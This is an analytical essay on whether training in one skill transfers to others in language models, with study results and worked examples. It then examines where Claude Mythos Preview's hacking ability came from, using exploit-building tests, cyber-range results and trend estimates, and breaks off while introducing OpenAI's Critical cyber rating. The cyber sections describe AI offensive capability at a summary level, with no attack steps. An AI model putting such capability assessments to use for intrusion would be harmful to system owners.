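In Epoch AI's data, the first principal component explained about half of the variance, and all of its weights were positive. That is a smaller share than in the studies above, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included tasks such as operating a computer and understanding video. The second component had positive weights for benchmarks that test models as agents, and negative weights for benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five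 lowest were all from OpenAI.

Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other agent tasks, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. That would be surprising if progress in one domain spread freely to all the others. But the second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent view. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy exercises for each industry if general training were enough. Even this isn't conclusive, because the specialised exercises might also improve performance in other domains.

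Knowing which explanation is correct also wouldn't fully settle whether skills transfer. Suppose a single underlying ability exists, but only larger models and more pretraining can raise it. The deep explanation would then be correct, yet extra training in programming would not improve hacking.

Scores on two skills can be perfectly correlated even if training in one does nothing for the other. In an invented example, a company trains one model a year for four years. Every 1,000 programming exercises add five points to a model's programming score, and every 1,000 hacking exercises add five points to its hacking score, but neither kind of exercise affects the other score. The company has a larger budget each year and always buys twice as many programming exercises as hacking exercises.

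| Model | Programming exercises | Hacking exercises | Programming score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 15% |
| B | 4,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 20% |
| C | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 25% |
| D | 8,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 30% |

The hacking score is always half the programming score, so the correlation is 1 and the first principal component explains 100% of the variance. An analyst who saw only the last two columns might conclude that programming skill produces hacking skill, although in this example neither skill affects the other.

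### When a correlation is enough for a forecast

The analyst could still make good predictions from those two columns. If the company's next model scores 70% at programming, the analyst would predict a hacking score of 35%. That prediction will be right as long as the company keeps buying both kinds of exercise in the same proportion. If it instead buys 10,000 programming exercises and only 1,000 hacking exercises, the programming score will still be 70%, but the hacking score will be 15%.

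Real data support the optimistic half of this example. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks, using a relationship fitted only to weaker models. GPT-4 was more capable than those models, but its training was broadly similar to theirs.

In a harder test, Kearns set aside each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the results of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's own method and 1.47 with principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.56. Scores on other tasks were therefore much better predictors than size, but their accuracy varied greatly by task. With Kearns's method, the error was 0.08 for questions about a table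 of penguins and 5.88 for questions about the timing of a sequence of events.

Predictions can also fail when a test is unusual. Epoch AI suggested finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether it follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, spatial memory and adapting to changed rules. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, but for one part, pattern puzzles shown as images, the correlation was only 0.09. Neither figure is precise with so few models, but the general average would have been almost no help in predicting which of them could solve the image puzzles.

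A profile of several abilities may work better than a single number for tasks like these. The ADeLe Team tested how well its profiles predict which questions a model will answer correctly. The score is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly a higher chance of success than one it answered incorrectly, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for GPT-4o scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. Across all 15 models, scores on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed this version in early 2025.

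All these methods predict how a finished model will perform. A developer deciding whether to buy more programming exercises needs to know how those exercises would affect the model's hacking score, which a table of finished models doesn't show. In the invented example, the four original models would have the same programming and hacking scores if the company had bought no hacking exercises and programming practice had raised both.

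## Training on one subject and testing on another

Since 2025, several groups have studied whether training in one subject causes gains in another by training copies of the same model on one subject each and testing them on others. They have mostly used small open models. They find transfer, especially between mathematics and code, but disagree about its size and sometimes its direction. They disagree partly because training can draw out abilities the model already had.

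### Learning by practice and by copying

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other tasks. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, using two methods to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems.

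The researchers trained one copy of the model with supervised fine-tuning. They had a larger model write solutions, kept those with correct final answers, and trained the copy to reproduce them. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

Both became much better at mathematics. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with copying and to 53.8% with practice. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, practice raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while copying lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, practice made almost no difference (69.2% to 70.0%), but copying cut the score to 42.3%.

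However, copying raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 55.9%, nearly as much as practice did. It also raised the score on a planning benchmark from 10.7% to 68.6%, and practice had a similar effect. Such a large jump after training on mathematics probably means that the base model had been failing to answer in the required form.

That one benchmark also distorts the study's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average percentage gain on other tasks by the percentage gain in mathematics. A second copying model, trained on solutions without extended reasoning, scored +742 on other reasoning tasks, against +80 for the practising model. This copying model gained little in mathematics, so its jump in planning was divided by a small number, which makes the raw scores a better guide than the index.

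Training is on-policy when a model learns from text it has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from another model or a person. A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the main cause of transfer, whether the model learns from rewards or from supervised examples. On this account, reinforcement learning transfers well because it normally trains a model on its own text.

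The proposed explanation is that the student drifts from its original behaviour. Another model's solutions contain many words the student would rarely have chosen, and learning to produce them also changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Huan and colleagues measured the drift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability. On IFEval, the divergence from the base model was 0.283 for one of the copying models and 0.019 for the practising model. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, a copying model chose many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long proof but not in an email.

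Training a model to copy answers can do similar damage within mathematics. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy counterexamples to false statements (*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, 2026). The share of true theorems that the model recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid counterexamples then raised it to 65%, although this training also used only false statements. The test contained only true theorems, so a model that called everything true would have scored 100%. The results therefore show a change in the model's bias towards answering "true" or "false" at least as much as a change in its ability to tell them apart.

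### Mathematics and code

Evidence of transfer is strongest between mathematics and code. *Magistral* (2025), a report from Mistral AI, describes training a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on one subject at a time. Training on mathematics alone raised the coding score by 15.6 points, to 38.3%, and training on code alone raised the mathematics score by 17.5 points, to 49.7%. Training directly on the tested subject gave 42.7% in coding and 62.5% in mathematics. Training on mathematics therefore produced about 78% as much improvement in coding as training on code did, while training on code produced about 58% as much improvement in mathematics as training on mathematics did. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reports large coding gains from training on mathematics alone, repeating an earlier result with a stronger starting model.

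Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, got less consistent results with Qwen2.5-7B. Training the base model on general mathematics problems raised its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 70% to 82%, but lowered its score on MBPP, a similar test, from 65% to 39%. It's hard to see how a change in programming skill could move the two scores in opposite directions when the tests are so alike. Training on an arithmetic game instead cut the average score on the two tests from 67% to 30%.

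Coding practice had mixed effects as well. It lowered the base model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, from 56.4% to 50.8%, but raised the score of the instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions, from 69% to 72%. Li and colleagues found that the base model formatted its answers inconsistently, which kept the grading software from extracting them.

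Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-based subjects. Training on mathematics helped with code more reliably than training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped on a group of knowledge tests covering law, finance and medicine. They also compared 18 existing open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the models' training subjects and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects, where 12 of the 18 models scored lower.

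### Science, logic and conversation

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) widened the comparison to six domains. The researchers trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from each domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose readily after training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it) rose mainly when the model trained on the same kind of task. The researchers kept the version of each model with the best average across all the tests, which favours versions that transferred well.

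Training on other subjects raised scores on easy mathematics and code tests more than on hard ones. In a separate comparison, training on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture raised the score on a difficult mathematics competition by 5.9 points but lowered the HumanEval score by 9.2 points.

*When Domains Interact* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 problems per domain. Training on science, logic or puzzles raised its MATH500 score by 18 to 24 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Its logic score rose by 77 points after logic training but by no more than 13 after training on any other domain. Training order affected the science score most. A model trained on science lost 12.9 points when it was then trained on mathematics, while a model trained on mathematics first ended 2.5 points above one trained on science alone.

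In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using a library of the same name, whose programs generate unlimited practice problems. Practice on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Practice on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, even though the model had learned little about the games themselves. Training also caused some small losses, such as a 2.3-point drop on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, after algebra practice.

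*Where and What to Reward?* reports that skill transferred better from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 79.2% on MATH500 after training on 5,000 chat prompts, compared with 79.8% after training on mathematics and 71.6% before either. In a comparison of chat answers, the model trained on chat had an adjusted win rate of 61.2%, and the model trained on mathematics had 29.9%.

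The table gives changes in percentage points, rounded to whole numbers. A dash means the comparison is missing. All rows show reinforcement learning except the one marked "copying".

| Training domain | Study and model size | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Huan and colleagues, 14B | +26 | +11 | +15 | – |
| Mathematics, copying | Huan and colleagues, 14B | +22 | −8 | +13 | – |
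| Mathematics | *Magistral*, 24B | +30 | +16 | – | – |
| Mathematics | Li and colleagues, 7B | +25 | −3 | – | +13 |
| Mathematics | *When Domains Interact*, 4B | +26 | – | +9 | +9 |
| Mathematics | *Where and What to Reward?*, 4B | +8 | +21 | 0 | – |
| Code | *Magistral*, 24B | +18 | +20 | – | – |
| Code | Li and colleagues, 7B | −3 | +6 | – | +13 |
| Science | *When Domains Interact*, 4B | +21 | – | +27 | +4 |
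| Logic | *When Domains Interact*, 4B | +24 | – | +13 | +77 |
| Puzzles | Li and colleagues, 7B | +7 | +4 | – | +53 |
| Chat | *Where and What to Reward?*, 4B | +8 | +18 | +6 | – |

The studies used different tests, so it is easier to compare whether scores rose or fell than by how much. Mathematics scores rose after training on nearly any subject. Code scores rose in most of the experiments, but not when Li and colleagues trained on mathematics. Their 13-point gains on logic puzzles also seem to contradict the finding that improving at logic requires training on logic.

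Much of that contradiction comes from one test, a set of grid puzzles called Zebra. The base model scored 0.3% on it. It scored about 20% after training on mathematics and 31% after training on code. The instruct version scored 31.5% with no extra training. The base model could probably solve some of these puzzles from the start but failed to present its answers properly.

Studies also disagree about whether mathematics is a good subject to train on. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the least transferable of six domains. In that study, training on 1,000 questions about tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, while training on 1,000 mathematics problems raised it by 5.0. But mathematics was the strongest of four training domains in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026),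 which calculates statistically guaranteed minimum accuracies instead of ordinary test scores. The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement, because mathematics looks more useful when the other tests are code or general reasoning than when they are tables and simulation.

### Shared reasoning steps

Training on one subject may help with another because both require some of the same steps, such as splitting a problem into parts, keeping track of conditions and checking a result. Hu and colleagues use this to explain why training on mathematics helps with code, and the reverse, but training on either does little for law or medicine, where problems have fewer fixed rules.

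The idea has a mathematical counterpart. Training makes small changes to a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of error. The gradient g is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the loss changes as each parameter increases. After a small training step on subject A, with step size η, the loss on subject B changes by approximately

change in loss on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if a model has two parameters, with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (2, −1), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, one step of practice on A lowers the loss on B by about 0.05. For a third subject with gradient (−1, 2), the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, so practising A makes the model slightly worse at that subject.

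Yang and colleagues used gradient alignment to decide which subject to train a model on next. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points compared with a method based only on how much the model was learning in each subject. So gradient alignment contains useful information about transfer.

The dot product is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why transfer is so often lopsided. The asymmetry might come from the effects of many training steps in a row, from one subject having more room to improve, or from the model already knowing much more about one of the subjects.

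### Drawing out ability and adding it

Reinforcement learning might add new abilities, or it might mostly make the model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably. The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the second possibility plausible. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

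Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can only reinforce answers that the model already finds occasionally, although over many rounds these improvements could add up to something new.

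Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16 = 1 − 0.9^16). If training raises its success rate to 60%, its score on a single-attempt test rises by 50 percentage points, even though the model could already find the answer by trying repeatedly. The training probably drew out an existing ability if the untrained model catches up when both are given many attempts, but it may have added a new one if the untrained model stays behind.

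Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. On a mathematics competition, their 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained version at 64 attempts. On newly generated logic puzzles, which were probably rare in pretraining, the trained models stayed ahead. This fits their transfer results, in which training in almost any domain could draw out the model's existing mathematical ability, but the model needed training on puzzles to learn these puzzles. They also cite earlier experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards improved mathematics scores, particularly in Qwen models.

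Most of the studies in the table used Qwen models, which are unusually responsive to training, so their results may not hold for other models. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated mathematics problems, Qwen gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and Meta's Llama gained 1.1.

Transfer looks larger than it is when training helps a model show ability it already had. Suppose a base model can solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems but gives a readable final answer only 60% of the time. Its score is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. If training on logic puzzles teaches it to give a readable answer 95% of the time, its score rises by 24.5 points to 66.5%, even though it can still solve only 70% of the problems.

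Something like this probably happened in *When Domains Interact*. At the start of training, the model scored about 10% on the science benchmark GPQA, where random guessing among four options would give 25%. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. *Where and What to Reward?* measured the same base model at 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of those questions. The 9-point gain in the table is therefore poor evidence that training on mathematics improves performance in science.

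Prompt format alone can change a model's score. Li and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles using one standard prompt layout. The model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with that layout and 1.8% with the layout normally used for Qwen models.

Format explains only part of the improvement. *Where and What to Reward?* sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that only 1.8% of the base model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Training on mathematics or chat reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to about 20%. The trained models also stayed ahead on competition mathematics at up to 32 attempts, though the base model might have caught up with more, as it did at 64 attempts in the six-domain study. But training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score by 4.8 points, compared with 7.6 points for 5,000 prompts. Such a large gain from so few prompts would be surprising if the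 model were learning mathematics from chat.

Training on a less relevant subject can serve as a control. In *When Domains Interact*, mathematics practice raised MATH500 scores by 25.7 points and puzzle practice raised them by 18.2. If the puzzles taught no mathematics, only about 7.5 points came from practising mathematics specifically. Gains from drawing out ability the model already had still matter to a forecaster, because the model performs better. But developers can draw out a given ability only once, so a trend built on such gains should slow unless pretraining keeps adding ability to draw out.

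### Code in pretraining

If post-training mostly draws out ability, the more important transfer may happen in pretraining. Researchers noticed by 2022 that models trained on code often reasoned well in ordinary language, but those models also differed in size and other data. In a more controlled test, *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms and world knowledge by up to 4.2%. Later studies of which kinds of code help had less uniform results, as in the experiment with ten categories of code.

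### Models trained on hacking challenges

Very little of this research covers hacking. Published work mostly asks whether training on hacking challenges makes models better at hacking.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that training on 486 recorded solutions to capture-the-flag challenges was enough to beat strong baselines by up to 9.9% on three hacking benchmarks. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained a model on randomly generated cryptography challenges, and the model became more reliable at using software tools. More reliable tool use could plausibly help in other domains, but that would need a direct test.

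The closest evidence on whether skill in security carries over to other subjects comes from an 8-billion-parameter model specialised for security. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) finds that specialisation did not damage the model's general abilities, and reports a 4.8% relative improvement in general reasoning over an earlier version. The report credits reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to the security material.

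There is slightly more evidence on transfer into hacking. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) says that training focused on code fails to transfer to security, while the *Feyospace* comparisons found both gains and losses. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested a related skill that hackers also need, operating a computer by typed commands. Training the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on about 10,300 software engineering examples raised its score on command-line tasks from 47.0% to 50.0%. The gain was modest compared with the variation between runs, and the experiment did not test whether training on command-line tasks improves software engineering.

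### From small models to the largest

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models probably have. They also answered mostly short questions, whereas a leading model may work on one program for hours. The experiments establish that practice in one subject can improve another, and that the training method can determine whether it does. But they don't give a number for predicting how much a leading model's hacking would improve after more programming practice.

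Evidence on how model size affects transfer is mixed. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that gains grew more with size in the training subjects than in other subjects. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their larger model stayed ahead of its base model in competition mathematics at every number of attempts they tested, so reinforcement learning may add more ability when the starting model is stronger.

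Leading models may gain less from training on an unrelated subject, because their developers have already taught them to follow instructions and present answers clearly. But long tasks could teach them planning and persistence, which short questions barely require.

Developers also rarely train on one subject alone. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six domains did about as well on each domain as training on that domain alone, though the mixture contained six times as many problems in total. Li and colleagues got their best overall average by combining mathematics, code and puzzles, but puzzle scores were lower than after training on puzzles alone. A company can therefore improve many skills at once with limited interference. Only an ablation would show which exercises caused which improvements, and public ablations are rare at the largest scale, although Moonshot's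 removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to one.

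## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: where the hacking skill came from

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, another general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skill. If the two models learned to hack mainly by practising programming, they are the most important examples so far of transfer into hacking.

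### What Anthropic said about the training

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

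On a natural reading, this statement rules out a deliberate effort to teach the model to break into browsers and operating systems. But Anthropic could still have included capture-the-flag challenges among its programming exercises, or had the model practise repairing security flaws, which would teach it a good deal about how such flaws arise. The statement also doesn't establish whether the skill came from transfer or from a larger model or more pretraining.

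Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its abilities and risks, doesn't establish where the model's hacking skill came from. It describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It says that "substantial" post-training followed to make the model behave according to Anthropic's principles, but the description of the training process doesn't mention programming or security exercises. The public web contains decades of security research, so the model had almost certainly been trained on a lot of text about hacking before post-training began.

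Four days after the announcement, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (Beren, 2026) proposed that most of the skill came from reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. Hacking suits this kind of training very well because there is an enormous supply of free software to practise on, and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic also already had suitable practice environments from training its models to program and testing them for dangerous skills.

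Beren trains language models but has no inside information about this one, and does not address Anthropic's denial. Beren's argument shows that such training would have been easy and tempting, but not that it happened. Beren also thinks that earlier training in software engineering mattered, because it made the model good enough to succeed at some attacks, and reinforcement learning could not have started without those successes.

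Beren also predicted that existing open models could probably reach a similar level within a year if someone trained them the same way. If they did, it would show that hacking exercises are enough to produce the skill, though Anthropic might still have produced it another way.

Anthropic apparently thinks hacking is at least partly separable from other skills. While training its next model, Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" hacking ability, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Opus 4.7 is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so this is not evidence that the experiments worked.

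### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Hacking into a program usually takes two skills. The first is finding a flaw, for example by reading the code and noticing a mistake. The second is building an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner would not allow. Many flaws only crash the program, and an expert can take a long time to build an exploit that uses one to control the computer.

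An experiment with the Firefox browser shows that a model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found many flaws in Firefox, but when Anthropic asked it to turn them into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, starting from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

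Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, even when the model had started from a different one. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws, and across both versions of the test it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. It was therefore much more reliable than the older models at building attacks, and somewhat more versatile.

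A second test measured both skills together. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3, and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, slightly more than twice as many, along with a handful at levels 3 and 4 and ten at level 5.

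### Long attacks magnify small improvements

In a cyber range, a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

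The average rose by six steps, but full completions went from none to three in ten. This is to be expected on long tasks. If an attack has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

chance of completing the attack = p^n

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 32-step task in 3% of its attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 96%, it completes the task in 27%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but a small gain per step still produces a much larger gain in completed tasks, including when the task is building an attack from a flaw. A sudden jump in completed attacks could therefore come from a modest, general gain in reliability, with no special training in hacking.

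AISI cautions that its range was easier than many real networks because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, it failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system.

Some early comparisons understated Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill because testers had used a preliminary version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes that version from the stronger one that Project Glasswing participants received in April. The April version completed the Cooling Tower test in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

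### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI measured the overall jump by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, using a variant of the method behind its general capabilities index. Most of these benchmarks test how well models build attacks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

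Both intervals lie entirely above zero, so each model was probably ahead of schedule. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. The two models looked similar at first, partly because testers had used the preliminary version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were nearly saturated. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests of building attacks.

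Anthropic also considers this the more important change. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks concerned them most in Anthropic's internal testing.

### More flaws found, but also more money spent

The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that tests this skill by itself, so it counted publicly recorded flaws at 21 notable organisations. The number of high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

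However, spending rose at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

A company can find far more flaws without a better model by spending more on runs. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search of about 1,000 runs that cost just under $20,000. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Suppose an older model has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run. Spending ten times as much, to do 1,000 runs instead of 100, would raise its chance of finding the flaw from 10% to 63%.

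There is also direct evidence that earlier models were good at this. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6 to the developers of Firefox, who confirmed every one. According to Epoch AI, the security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program.

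Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it already. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems any better than those tools had.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. That is plausible for curl, but a program with few flaws left is a poor test for comparing two tools. A better test would give both models the same budget and the same programs, chosen from those that haven't already been checked.

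Other organisations were more enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but these included OpenAI models. Both organisations received free access from Anthropic, so they are not entirely neutral.

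Mythos Preview may have made a larger practical difference by reducing the work that follows a search for flaws. A model that can build an attack can use it to confirm that a flaw is real. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Experts who checked 198 reports for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. If experts spend less time on false alarms, organisations can repair more flaws even when the model finds no more than earlier models did.

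### Was the jump specific to hacking?

If the jump in hacking was much larger than the jump in other skills, that would point to something specific, such as hacking exercises.

Anthropic tracks general capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based mostly on internal benchmarks. Anthropic found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. This range is too wide to compare with Epoch AI's result, but a later figure is easier to use. A comment on the essay *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes it from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7. The company's models had been gaining 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend:

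months ahead of trend = 12 × 5.8 / 13.6 = 5.1

The model was therefore about 5 months ahead in general capability and about 7 months ahead in hacking. The interval for hacking runs from 3 to 13 months, so the two jumps could easily be the same size, or the jump in hacking could be as much as 8 months larger. That range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the general figure, which is considerable because few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview.

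The two trends are also not quite comparable. Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, while Epoch AI's security index covers models from several developers. Some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks may test security, which would make the two jumps look more alike.

Beren reached a different conclusion from individual benchmarks, seeing huge gains in hacking, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas. But a model that already scores 91% can gain at most 9 points. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of the older model's failures that the new model eliminated. If a score rises from 80% to 90%, for example, failures fall by half, from 20% to 10%. The table shows this share for scores that Anthropic reports.

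| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known security flaws | 67% | 83% | 48% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 53.4% | 77.8% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 65.4% | 82% | 48% |
| USAMO 2026 | Mathematical proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.3% | 94.5% | 37% |
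| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many fields | 40.0% | 56.8% | 28% |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 72.7% | 79.6% | 25% |

On this measure, the gain on CyberGym was almost the same as the gains in software engineering and command-line work. This fits Anthropic's explanation fairly well, since Anthropic says those skills caused the security gain. The outlier is the USAMO, a mathematics olympiad, where Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%.

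The Firefox results fit less well. The number of successful attacks rose from almost none to 181 with Mythos Preview, a bigger change than on any benchmark in the table. Special training could explain this, but so could small gains in reliability at each step, which multiply over a long attack. The available scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Even if one cause raised all these skills, that cause may not have been transfer. Anthropic attributes the jump in general capability to advances by its human researchers and has kept the details secret. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes it to the model's size. Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus, and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the old trend. If Zvi is right, giving a smaller model more programming practice might not have had the same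 effect.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate how dangerous a model's abilities could be. The highest rating in cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches it by being able to do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

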